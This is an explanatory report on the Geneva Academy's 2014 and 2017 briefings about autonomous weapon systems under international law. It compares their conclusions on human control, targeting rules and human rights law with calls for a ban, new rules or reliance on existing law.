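# The Geneva Academy's Studies of Autonomous Weapons: Reception, Influence and Place in the Legal Debate

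## The Geneva Academy and the law its studies apply

Autonomous weapon systems (AWS), once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have debated whether existing international law is enough to govern them. The debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of arms. Researchers at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights published two legal studies of the question. Nathalie Weizmann and Milena Costas Trascasas wrote the first, *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* (Academy Briefing No. 8, November 2014), and Maya Brehm wrote the second, *Defending the Boundary* (Academy Briefing No. 9, 2017).

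### The institution and its work

The University of Geneva and the Geneva Graduate Institute founded the Geneva Academy in 2007 as a joint centre for teaching, research and policy advice. It grew out of a smaller university centre for humanitarian law that dated from 2002. According to the Academy, its founders widened the remit in response to the creation of the UN Human Rights Council in 2006, because they wanted to extend Geneva's expertise in the law of war to human rights. Both weapons studies reflect this dual remit by covering police-type force as well as combat.

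The Academy is still active. Its older web pages, including those for the two weapons projects, are now on an archive site, but the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Joint Centres* page lists it as one of three centres shared with the University. In January 2026 the two parent institutions gave it a new structure headed by one co-president from each. Paola Gaeta, a former director, represents the Institute, and Frédéric Bernard has represented the University since July 2026.

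The work on autonomous weapons began as part of a project on armed drones. The research team was Stuart Casey-Maslen, Costas Trascasas and Weizmann, according to the Geneva Academy's *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* page. In December 2013 the Academy and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held an expert meeting on both technologies, and the 2014 briefing followed eleven months later. The briefing covers the rules on when one state may use force against another (*jus ad bellum*), the law of policing, the law of armed conflict, the legal review of new weapons, and accountability.

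Brehm carried out the second project alone and finished it in May 2017. According to the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian and Human Rights Law* page, she asked against whom or what people may use force with an AWS, where and when, and what procedures they must follow before, during and after. She left *jus ad bellum* aside and drew heavily on human rights case law, especially from the European Court of Human Rights. The Academy also issued a short research brief of her findings for policy makers and advocacy groups.

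Later work moved towards military uses of artificial intelligence more broadly. The Academy started a project on the digitalization of armed conflict in September 2020, and in August 2024 it published Leif Monnett's research brief *Sending Up a Flare*, on the risks of AWS spreading to more states and to armed groups. It also worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of war. They held two expert workshops on AI decision-support systems, software that helps commanders decide on the use of force. Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Academy drafted the resulting report, with contributions from Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC, and the Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024) announced it on 13 May 2024. According to the ICRC's *Artificial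 intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* page, they chose the topic because a decade of legal discussion had concentrated on AWS while armies were putting AI to many other uses. A further joint report, described in Digital Watch's *ICRC and Geneva Academy publish joint report on civilian involvement*, dealt with civilians who take part in cyber operations during armed conflict.

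The two briefings, written two and a half years apart by three researchers, do not set out an institutional position on autonomous weapons. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs funded both, and both carry disclaimers that the views are the authors' own. The 2017 disclaimer adds that the project's supporters and the people who commented on the draft do not necessarily share Brehm's views. The disclaimers matter because Switzerland took part in the CCW talks and submitted its own working paper in 2016. Brehm also gives a personal view in places. She counts herself among those who see AWS as part of a broader trend of automated killing and who, she adds, tend to doubt that such weapons are inevitable.

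### Humanitarian law and human rights law

One of the weapons Brehm describes, the Super aEgis II, makes the legal concepts easier to follow. It is a sentry gun made by the South Korean company DoDaam. An operator sets the perimeter it scans. DoDaam advertises that the gun can detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. Buyers can fit it with a 12.7mm machine gun or a 40mm grenade launcher, among other weapons. It stands in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. According to press reports, it also stands at three airbases in the United Arab Emirates, at the royal palace in Abu Dhabi, and at airports and power plants elsewhere.

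International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what the parties may attack. If fighting resumed between the Koreas, three of its rules would bind whoever switched the gun on. The rule of distinction allows them to attack soldiers and military objects but never civilians, so they could not set the gun to fire at every human shape in a strip where farmers work. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Firing a grenade at one infiltrator beside a full bus would very probably break this rule. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. The gun's operators might have to shrink the perimeter at harvest time, or switch the weapon off when refugees approach.

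Unlike the rules of ordinary policing, IHL also permits categorical targeting, which means attacking people or objects because of the class they belong to. Soldiers may shoot an enemy combatant who is asleep or walking away simply because that person belongs to the opposing forces, unless the combatant has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

International human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals against the state, in peacetime and, alongside IHL, in war. Its law enforcement rules, which the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms set out in detail, allow lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, Brehm explains, force must be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. Suppose the sentry gun guards a power plant in a country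 at peace. A human guard there may shoot an intruder who is about to kill a colleague, but may not shoot someone merely for climbing the fence. Such force must be individuated, meaning that what this particular person is doing at this moment must justify it. "Proportionality" also has a different meaning here. In policing it means weighing the harm to the intruder against the threat the intruder poses, whereas in IHL the harm that counts is harm to civilians and civilian property, not the death of an enemy soldier.

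Human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict. Soldiers who run a checkpoint or disperse a riot during a conflict are doing police work, and lawyers disagree about where such work ends and the conduct of hostilities, the fighting between the parties, begins. Brehm assumes that force used through an AWS in wartime may fall on either side of that line. She observes that most earlier writers had concentrated on the IHL targeting rules, and suggests they did so because they pictured AWS in combat and because the CCW talks deal only with weapons as means of warfare.

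All these duties fall on people. Brehm regards an AWS as an artefact that performs calculations and makes no legal judgements, and she cites the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* for the point that an object cannot bear an obligation. The dispute is over whether a person can discharge the duty by relying on the machine's calculations. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, legal scholars whom Brehm cites, distinguish rules from standards. A computer can apply a rule, such as when it works out the path of an artillery shell, but they find it hard to imagine one applying a standard like proportionality, where nobody can specify the right answer in advance. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, was convinced in 2007 that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers.

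### Weapon reviews, human control and the CCW

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine, before deploying a new weapon, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. An army buying the sentry gun would have to find out, for instance, whether the gun's sensors can tell a rifle from a hoe at two kilometres in the dark. Brehm notes that a matching duty arguably exists in customary law, which would extend it to states outside the Protocol. Article 36 is also the name of a British non-governmental organisation.

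Brehm cites that organisation's 2013 memorandum to CCW delegates, among other texts, for another idea, meaningful human control. This is a standard for how much people must understand, limit and supervise a weapon's use of force. Its content is disputed, and some prefer "appropriate" or "effective" control. On Brehm's legal reading, the people who use an AWS must have the opportunity and the capacity to assess whether they are complying with the law, and to take every step that it requires of them. This is harder when a machine selects the targets, because they are less able to foresee whom it will hit, when, and in what surroundings. An unforeseen change in those surroundings can also make the machine behave unpredictably.

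Landmines can be controlled without anyone supervising each explosion. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines requires its parties to record where they lay mines, fence and mark the areas, and clear them later. These measures limit where and for how long the mines can explode. Many governments came to think them inadequate for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they adopted a separate treaty that bans those mines. Brehm concludes from this history that the law already allows weapons to act "on their own" within limits, and that states can change their minds about where the limits lie.

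The CCW is a framework convention to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the one on mines. Their talks on AWS began with informal expert meetings, in May 2014 under a French chair and in April 2015 and April 2016 under a German one. In December 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The first briefing appeared six months after the first informal meeting, and the second appeared five months after states set up the group.

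### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas defined an AWS narrowly, as a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human override. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American policy, defines it more widely, as any weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Department expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, and calls these operator-supervised. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the main definition keeps its 2012 wording, minus the word "human" before "operator", so it predates both briefings. In 2014 the ICRC proposed a third approach, based on autonomy in "critical functions". Brehm explains that such a weapon can detect, track, select and attack a target without direct human intervention, where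 "direct" means close in space, time or causation.

Whether the sentry gun counts as an AWS depends on the definition used. DoDaam's original version had an auto-firing system. Suppose the gun is in that mode and a guard at a screen can press a button to stop it. The gun finds a person, selects that person as a target and fires unless the guard steps in. Under the Department of Defense's definition, this is an operator-supervised AWS. It is also an AWS on the ICRC's approach, since the gun performs the critical functions itself. It is not one under the 2014 briefing's definition, because the guard can override it. If the button were disconnected, the gun would meet all three definitions.

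The narrow definition would leave out the gun even if its guard had only two seconds to react, or was watching a dozen screens, and so had little real chance to override it. The wider definitions include such cases, but they can also cover existing missile defences, which some participants in the CCW talks wanted to keep out of the discussion. The conclusions of the 2014 briefing therefore concern a smaller class of weapons than American officials mean when they use the same words.

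DoDaam's customers were uneasy about the auto-firing mode, and by the time Brehm wrote, a human operator had to unlock the gun before it could fire. She concluded that no deployed sentry system was then selecting and attacking targets without direct human intervention. Even a gun that must be unlocked could count as autonomous under the American directive, depending on how it is used. The Department of Defense treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, while a model of tank is only a general class. A guard who picks out one intruder and then unlocks the gun has selected a target, but one who unlocks it and leaves it to fire at whoever enters the strip has selected only a class, which makes the weapon autonomous under the directive.

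If the Pentagon classes a weapon as an AWS, senior officials must normally approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. The Department exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vessels against objects such as incoming missiles, but not sentry guns that fire at people. The directive does not cover mines, although the Department's *Law of War Manual* described them in 2015 as "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

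There is still no agreement on terms. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) wrote that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed the lack of any shared meaning, and called for an update of the American definitions. In 2017, Brehm chose not to settle on a tight definition. She thought one might not be constructive at that stage, because people who disagreed about the term also disagreed about what was wrong with the weapons. It is also hard in practice to determine where an AWS begins and ends, because parts of it may be software or may be far from the gun. She instead described an AWS schematically, as a weapon system with sensors, algorithms and "effectors" (the parts that deliver the force). This description was loose enough for her to discuss the sentry gun however its owner had set it up.

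## What the 2014 and 2017 briefings conclude

All three researchers found that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but does not ban them outright. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas conclude that lawful use depends mainly on the weapon's surroundings and on proof that it works, while Brehm concludes that it depends on what the weapon's users do.

### The 2014 briefing: a conditional answer

The UN Charter allows states to use force against each other only in self-defence against an armed attack or with Security Council authorisation. These conditions are the same for an AWS as for a rifle. They apply to a government's decision to use force, so the difficult case is a weapon that might fire across a border before any official has made that decision.

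The weapon itself must meet a higher standard in law enforcement, because the last-resort test depends on a person's behaviour and intention. An AWS as the 2014 briefing defines it, which nobody can override, would have to produce the right result every time without human help.

Weizmann and Costas Trascasas conclude that some AWS may be lawful in the conduct of hostilities when used in static, uncluttered settings. A weapon that attacks tanks in an empty stretch of desert, for example, has few opportunities to hit the wrong thing. Lawful use is much harder in populated settings, because civilians come and go, fighters mix with residents, and the expected civilian harm changes from one minute to the next.

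In an Article 36 review, a state would have to find out which of these settings a particular weapon can cope with. Reviewers could infer little about its performance in a town from good results in the desert. Accountability is also difficult. A court cannot try a machine, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a commander who neither chose the target nor expected the result. The state can still be responsible even if no individual is found guilty.

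The two researchers hold overall that nobody should use an AWS until it demonstrably complies with the law. This places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. How much the state must prove depends on what counts as a demonstration, since a weapon that passes a thousand trials on a test range may still face conditions in the field that the trials did not include.

### How human control affects which law applies

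Brehm first asks whether the IHL targeting rules apply at all. She concludes that IHL is never the only relevant law and often not the main one. In her account, law enforcement rules apply by default, even during an armed conflict, and the looser rules of combat displace them only under certain conditions. She uses three legal disputes to show that these conditions include human intent and control.

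One concerns wars that begin by accident. Suppose a sentry gun on a peaceful border fires at the neighbouring state's guards because someone set its range too wide. Most scholars hold that a single use of force between states, however small, can begin an international armed conflict. Djemila Carron, whose doctoral thesis Brehm relies on, adds that the force must express one state's intention to fight another. The ICRC likewise excludes mistakes. Nobody installed this gun for war or decided to shoot these guards, so on Brehm's reading its shots cannot start an armed conflict in law, and human rights standards still govern them. But the neighbour may assume the attack was deliberate and shoot back.

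A related dispute is over which force used during a war counts as part of the hostilities. Force counts only if people intend it to help one side by harming the other, a link lawyers call the belligerent nexus. Brehm presumes this link for everything an AWS fires at after soldiers switch it on to fight the enemy. She does not presume it if they installed the weapon to protect a power plant, and law enforcement rules continue to apply.

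Control can also narrow the scope of the combat rules. Gloria Gaggioli and Robert Kolb, whom she cites, would apply those rules only where the target is legitimate under IHL, the violence is intense, and the state has too little control over the person to make an arrest. Many experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting disagreed. They thought the main test was the target's status, function or conduct, which would allow soldiers to attack an enemy combatant anywhere.

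The remaining dispute is about force used abroad. Human rights treaties protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means its territory, and the European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent in extending jurisdiction further. In *Banković* (2001) it held that NATO air strikes did not bring the victims within the attacking states' jurisdiction. In *Pad* (2007) it accepted that Turkey had jurisdiction over the victims of fire from its helicopters near the Iranian border. In *Jaloud* (2014) it found that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over a death at an Iraqi checkpoint, although Dutch soldiers were not manning it.

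Brehm calls the position of AWS uncertain. Some lawyers regard targeted killing as an exercise of control over the victim, but the analogy is weaker for a weapon that searches for patterns, because it does not pick out a known individual. She finds it more persuasive that constant surveillance with the power to fire at once is a form of control. Otherwise a state could escape its treaty duties by building a weapon that reduces its control over each shot.

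She concludes that, however each dispute is resolved, in practice the people using an AWS must be able to work out in time which rules apply, and to change the operation when different rules begin to apply.

### Individuated force

Brehm finds that human rights law leaves very little room for AWS. There was hardly any case law on automated killing, so she looked at mines and border guards instead. Between 1961 and 1989, many people died trying to leave East Germany. Guards shot some of them, and others were killed by mines or by "automatic-fire systems", which were fragmentation mines mounted on the fence and set off by trip-wires. Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten, the former head of the border troops, later told the UN Human Rights Committee that the mines lay in fenced military zones with clear warning signs, and that people knew the danger. Brehm points out that advocates of autonomous sentries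 make very similar arguments about the Korean Demilitarized Zone.

The European Court rejected such a defence in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001). It objected to the automatic and indiscriminate effect of the devices and to the categorical orders for guards to "annihilate" border violators. The case is imperfect authority on autonomous weapons because, as Brehm acknowledges, the Court did not assess the devices in isolation, and it gave weight to the fact that the regime kept almost a whole population from leaving the country.

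*Paşa and Erkan Erol v Turkey* (2006) is closer to the ordinary use of a sentry gun. Turkish forces had mined the ground around their station, and a boy lost his leg when he followed his sheep into the area. The Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the station, but still found a violation of the right to life because a fence, warning signs and notice to the villagers were clearly insufficient on land where the village grazed its animals. Brehm infers that if a weapon can hit anyone who enters an area, the state must effectively keep out everyone it may not lawfully kill. She warns that the judgment carries less weight because the Court misidentified the treaty law on mines.

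Better sensors would not remove the difficulty, because the right to life belongs to everyone, including criminals. A machine that could reliably identify a category of suspects would still have no lawful reason to kill a particular one. Brehm supports this with cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, including *Kakoulli v Turkey* (2005) and *Kallis and Androulla Panayi v Turkey* (2009). She reads them as showing that soldiers must assess whether lethal force is absolutely necessary even when someone ignores a warning, seems to be armed or wears an enemy uniform. In *Kallis and Androulla Panayi*, a Cypriot guard had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. A gun programmed to treat his uniform and his crossing as proof of hostility could not have taken account of the greeting.

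Using a machine can even remove the justification for killing. A guard may shoot an intruder to save his own life, but if he is sitting safely at a screen, the intruder may threaten nobody. Brehm concludes that people must be personally engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities. She leaves open one possible exception, which Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had described. Police might use facial recognition to time a shot at a hostage-taker who is exposed for only a split second. People would already have chosen the target, and they would supervise the system constantly within very narrow limits.

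The requirement still applies if the gun fires pepper spray, because supposedly non-lethal weapons can kill or injure. Holding someone even briefly may also amount to a deprivation of liberty. In *Gahramanov v Azerbaijan* (2013), border officers at an airport held a passenger because of an error in a database. The European Court did not regard this as a deprivation of liberty, and Brehm notes that an official's intervention had allowed a timely correction.

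### Categorical targeting and the limits of an attack

IHL leaves more scope for using AWS because it permits categorical targeting. Brehm accepts that an AWS with a restricted range and a short operating time can arguably be used on the presumption that anything with the shape and heat signature of an enemy tank is a lawful target. This presumption weakens as the area grows, the time lengthens or the target description broadens. It is weakest when the description includes human shapes, since a person can be a civilian, a medic or a soldier who has surrendered. In the 1970s states adopted a definition of legitimate objects of attack that attackers must apply to the circumstances of the moment, having declined to draw up a list.

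How long people may let a sentry gun operate on its own depends partly on the meaning of "attack", because on a widely held view the main targeting rules apply only to attacks. The drafters of Additional Protocol I reportedly thought that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. Applied strictly to a sentry gun, this could make every selection of a target a separate attack that people would have to assess, leaving little or no room for autonomy. On a wider view, the attack begins when soldiers activate the gun and covers everything it may later hit. A commander could then rely on a single assessment for months.

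Brehm does not settle on either definition. She argues that people must set limits of time and space for every attack, so that they can recognise when circumstances change and respond. A cruise missile, for example, can be lawful even if nobody approves its last few seconds of flight, as long as its independent operation is sufficiently limited.

She then has to say how closely people must watch the weapon within those limits, and the scholars she cites disagree about this. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher envisaged algorithms with adjustable thresholds for doubt and civilian harm. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that the duty to take constant care rules out final targeting decisions that nobody can alter as events unfold. Peter Margulies took a middle position that he calls "dynamic diligence". He would not require people to approve each target in advance, but would limit the weapon's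 independent operation and require frequent, periodic checks.

Brehm bases her own standard, "continuous or at least frequent, periodic" human control over individual attacks, on the last two views. In the body of her study, she says only that the IHL rules suggest this standard, and she admits that their procedural requirements are unclear in many respects. In her opening list of key messages, however, she writes that people "must" exercise such control. The more cautious wording fits her evidence better, because she relies on contested scholarly readings and cites no court that has adopted the standard.

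### One sentry gun, three encounters

A sentry gun on an international border shows how these requirements differ. If an unarmed man climbs the fence in peacetime, the gun may detect him and alert a guard, but neither the guard nor the gun may use lethal force against him, because he threatens nobody's life. To stop him with pepper spray, the guard must look at what he is doing and personally decide to use it. A decision made the week before to have the gun spray all intruders would not be enough.

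The two countries then go to war, and an enemy infantry unit advances on the same fence. Before the gun can lawfully fire under the rules of combat, someone has to switch it from border control to combat. The people in charge must choose the sector it covers and the hours it operates, and take feasible steps to find out whether civilians are still there. They may then let it target enemy soldiers as a class, if they can justify inferring that the human shapes in this sector are soldiers. They must monitor it continuously or check it often, and be able to suspend the attack. On the more permissive version of Brehm's standard, they need not approve each soldier as a target.

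If one of the soldiers drops his rifle and raises his hands, nobody may attack him. Signals of surrender depend on context, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued, and recognising them means interpreting a person's intentions. Brehm therefore holds that humans must be closely involved when a lawful target becomes a protected person. Checking the gun every ten minutes would not protect a soldier who surrendered between checks. Someone must be watching and able to stop the gun in time, or the army must keep it from firing at people on its own.

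Once the army has captured him, the rules become stricter again. The Third Geneva Convention calls the use of weapons against escaping prisoners an extreme measure and requires guards always to give a warning first. According to the ICRC's commentary, guards may not open fire automatically even when a prisoner crosses a "death line". If the army moved the sentry gun to the prison camp and set it to shoot anyone who tried to escape, Brehm would consider this unlawful under both bodies of law.

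### Surveillance, profiling and dignity

Brehm also objects to how an algorithm finds a target before the weapon fires. To find people who match a description, an AWS has to observe them, and it may draw on records of their movements and contacts. In *Szabó and Vissy v Hungary* (2016), the European Court expressed serious concern that large-scale interception could lead to unlimited surveillance of large numbers of citizens. The European Union's Court of Justice went further in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), holding that even the fight against terrorism cannot by itself justify general and indiscriminate retention of communications data.

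The next step is profiling, in which the authorities infer from a person's observable traits that they belong to a dangerous group. *Shimovolos v Russia* (2011) concerned a human rights activist whom the police had stopped because his name was in a database of potential extremists. The European Court found this impermissible because it amounted to a general policy against a category of people the authorities considered dangerous. Brehm also cites a 2006 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about a computerised search for terrorist "sleepers" that had affected between 200,000 and 300,000 people. The court required a concrete threat and did not accept a general state of tension as sufficient reason.

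IHL permits some targeting by category but forbids adverse distinctions based on race, sex, religion or national origin. A profile that treats young men of one religion in one district as fighters may therefore be unlawful in war as well.

Brehm's argument from dignity concerns error. A matching algorithm needs a threshold, and whoever sets it accepts in advance that some of the people it selects will be the wrong ones. Brehm distinguishes this from an officer's allowance for the inaccuracy of artillery when ordering a particular bombardment. She calls the result "calculated blindness" to individual circumstances and considers it an affront to human dignity. She wants people to stay involved enough in targeting to explain the reasoning behind each selection an algorithm makes. Her model is European data protection law, including a 2016 EU directive on policing that gives people safeguards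 against purely automated decisions, although the directive does not cover national security.

These objections apply more strongly to some AWS than to others. A gun that fires only at tanks does not need to profile people, whereas a drone that targets suspected militants by their habits does. Brehm recognises that the objections also apply to weapons that are not autonomous. A human drone pilot who relies on the same profile exposes people to much the same surveillance and discrimination, and having a pilot helps only if the pilot can question the computer's selections.

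### Why existing law is not enough for Brehm

The Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), which announced the study, gives two reasons why Brehm wants a new rule even if the law already demands so much control. Lawyers disagree so much about which existing norms apply, and what they mean, that the norms are a poor guide. States might also keep the old rules in form while giving them a radically different meaning. For example, if the word "attack" came to cover a deployment lasting months, the duty to take precautions in attack would remain in the treaty, but people might carry it out only once.

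She therefore called for an explicit legal requirement to exercise meaningful human control over weapons, and thought the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts was well placed to write it. That forum limits what the rule could achieve because, as Brehm notes, the CCW does not apply to policing, even during an armed conflict. Her strictest requirements concern policing. She wanted the CCW talks to take account of human rights law, but a CCW protocol would not by itself govern a sentry gun at a power plant in peacetime.

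### Differences between the briefings, and what they leave open

The 2014 position could become more permissive as technology improves. If engineers showed that an AWS complied with the law in a crowded town, it would meet Weizmann and Costas Trascasas's condition there. Brehm would still ask who was controlling the attack, and outside the conduct of hostilities she would require a person to be involved in each use of force, however accurate the weapon. The weapons that the 2014 briefing covers, which no human can override, could meet her standard only if their independent operation were so short and confined that nobody would need to intervene.

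Brehm also gives far more attention to border control, privacy and discrimination. All three researchers agree that the setting matters. The 2014 briefing treats it mainly as a condition for using the weapon at all, and the 2017 briefing adds that people have to keep checking it during the attack.

The largest gap in the 2017 briefing is its treatment of the relationship between IHL and human rights law. Brehm describes the relationship as complex and unsettled and says that a full treatment is beyond her scope. Yet many of her results depend on it, because human rights duties apply in war only to the extent that IHL does not displace them. Her reliance on the European Court of Human Rights adds to the uncertainty, because the United States, Israel and South Korea are not parties to the European Convention. The United States also denies that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights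 applies to its actions abroad. Customary human rights law protects life in nearly the same terms, but victims could invoke it in fewer courts.

"Periodic" control has no stated interval either. Hourly checks might be enough for a weapon that searches for warships on an empty sea, but far too infrequent for a gun beside a road. For Brehm, the interval depends on the need for people to notice changes in time to act on them. A commander therefore has a reason to check more often where events move quickly, but a reviewer or court has no figure for judging whether the commander checked often enough.

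## How the briefings compare with calls for a ban, new rules or existing law

Governments, campaigners and scholars have taken three main positions on autonomous weapons. Some want a treaty that bans them, others want new rules that would prohibit certain kinds and limit the rest, and a third group holds that existing law is enough. Neither briefing fits any of these positions exactly.

### The case for a ban

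In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons", meaning those that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. They argued that the hardest legal judgements in war depend on human understanding, which they doubted programmers could reproduce. For example, a soldier may have to infer a stranger's intentions from his behaviour, or weigh civilian deaths against military gain without a formula. They also argued that machines would lack the reluctance to kill that sometimes restrains soldiers, and that courts might find nobody criminally responsible for the deaths the machines caused.

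Supporters of a ban preferred it to regulation because a simple prohibition is easier to enforce than a list of permitted uses, and because the stigma it creates can influence even states that stay outside the treaty. They also had a precedent for acting early. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned blinding laser weapons before armies had made wide use of them.

Human Rights Watch's current proposal is more detailed. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also written with the Harvard clinic, calls for a treaty that would cover policing as well as war and impose three main obligations. States would have to keep meaningful human control over all use of force. They would have to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without such control, and any that target people. For the remaining weapons, they would have to follow rules that keep control meaningful, such as limits on the area and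 duration of an operation.

Human Rights Watch objects to autonomous weapons that target people, even if their sensors are good. Such a weapon recognises its victims by proxies such as weight, heat or sound, which Human Rights Watch calls "digital dehumanization". The weapon may also change the behaviour it is supposed to assess, because someone who faces a machine may not know how to act and may show fear, which the machine may then register as a threat.

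### The case for new rules

The ICRC (2021) asked states to agree on international limits promptly, while the technology was still developing. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those designed or used to apply force against people. All other autonomous weapons would be subject to human supervision and to limits on targets, duration, area and scale. The ICRC has since described the aim as preventing the most unacceptable weapons. It argues that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons but leaves some questions unanswered, and that clear rules would also spare developers legal risk and costly redesigns.

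The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restricting AWS to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these will almost certainly still be military objectives when the weapon strikes. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, and it may be full of commuters by the time of the strike. The paper also proposed banning any AWS that the presence of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an AWS aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

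The ICRC and Human Rights Watch now call for similar treaties. They differ over scope, because Human Rights Watch wants a single treaty to cover both war and policing. They also differ over how explicitly the treaty must require human control. The ICRC thinks human control should guide how a treaty is drafted and interpreted, even if the text never lists it as a requirement.

### The case for existing law

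Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher set out this position in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They distinguish whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether a particular use of it is unlawful, two questions they think advocates of a ban confuse. They argue that even an AWS that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier has lawful uses, such as attacking tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. Existing law on indiscriminate attacks already forbids a commander to send the same weapon into a town. They also argue that humans remain involved, since they program the weapon, set its limits and decide when to launch it.

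In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also argue that a ban would be hard to enforce. Autonomy arrives in small steps, through better sensors, navigation and self-defence functions, so it would be hard to define in a treaty which step to prohibit. The states most likely to abuse the weapons would also be the least likely to obey a ban. They add that if machines can eventually aim more accurately than frightened soldiers, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. They prefer that states develop shared standards gradually, through legal reviews of weapons and national policy.

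The United States has taken a similar position. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which retells a Guardian report of 6 November, it largely favours leaving individual states to impose controls in line with IHL. Russia also opposes new binding rules. Turkey explained its opposition on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement in the CCW group's text set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

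### Where each briefing stands

The 2014 briefing is closest to the existing-law position. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas reach much the same conclusion about using autonomous weapons in deserts as Schmitt and Thurnher, and they derive their conditions from rules that already bind states. But they put the burden of proving compliance on the weapon's owner. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, later took a similarly conditional view. According to Human Rights Watch, the committee advised in General Comment No. 36 against developing and operating weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or peace, unless their use is shown to conform with the right to life.

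Brehm, like the ICRC, wants new rules, but she is stricter about control because she wants the law to require it expressly. She would also sometimes let soldiers use an AWS against enemy combatants as a class, which the ICRC and Human Rights Watch would both prohibit. Outside the conduct of hostilities, however, her demand that a person be engaged in every use of force has nearly the same effect as a ban.

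Critics have attacked several kinds of view that the briefings share with other writers. The objections discussed below do not depend on a reading of the briefings themselves.

### Whether lawful uses justify the weapon

The second argument that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic rebut in *Making the Case* is that armies could limit AWS to situations where the weapons would comply with the law. They reply that a few narrow, constructed examples do not make a weapon legitimate, because armies that had it would probably use it more widely. This objection applies directly to the 2014 briefing, which allows some AWS in static, uncluttered settings.

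Defenders of existing law can answer that almost any weapon can be misused. A commander who fires artillery into a crowded market commits a crime, but nobody concludes that states should ban artillery. The 2014 briefing also has a safeguard, since evidence that a weapon works in the desert would not meet the briefing's condition for using it in a town.

That safeguard depends on a government judging its own weapon honestly, often in secret and during a war. The history of landmines supports Human Rights Watch here, since many governments came to find the CCW's rules on marking and fencing inadequate and chose a ban. More recent evidence also supports its view. In a December 2025 position paper, the ICRC described a trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, armies may use autonomous weapons.

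The objection is a prediction about how armies will behave, so it is stronger for some weapons than for others. A naval system that can hit only incoming missiles is unlikely to be misused against a village. Human Rights Watch's 2025 proposal reflects this difference. It would prohibit weapons that target people and regulate those that target objects and remain under meaningful control. The ICRC's proposal would go further by writing one of the narrow settings into the treaty, a limit to military objectives by nature. Commanders would then no longer have to decide whether a bus was a suitable target for an AWS. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas leave that decision to the army and its reviewers, which is the weaker protection if the pressure to widen the weapon's use is as strong as the ICRC reports.

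### Human rights law in a forum about warfare

Brehm wanted the CCW talks to take account of human rights law, and Human Rights Watch has pressed for the same. It argues that human rights law is the only body of law that covers every likely use of these weapons, because it applies in both peace and war. In the organisation's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), delivered in Geneva on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked states to add references to human rights law to the CCW group's draft, though she was willing to leave the additions until negotiations began. She also welcomed the phrase "applicable international law, in particular IHL", because it acknowledges that other law is relevant.

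One argument for leaving human rights law out is that the CCW's remit excludes policing. Including it would also give delegations that disagree about whether human rights treaties apply to their soldiers abroad another reason to withhold consent. The ICRC's proposal partly answers this argument. It would ban weapons built to target people, and one reason it gives is the danger that they will end up with the police. Because the ban would cover development as well as use, it could keep such weapons out of police hands without the CCW regulating police conduct.

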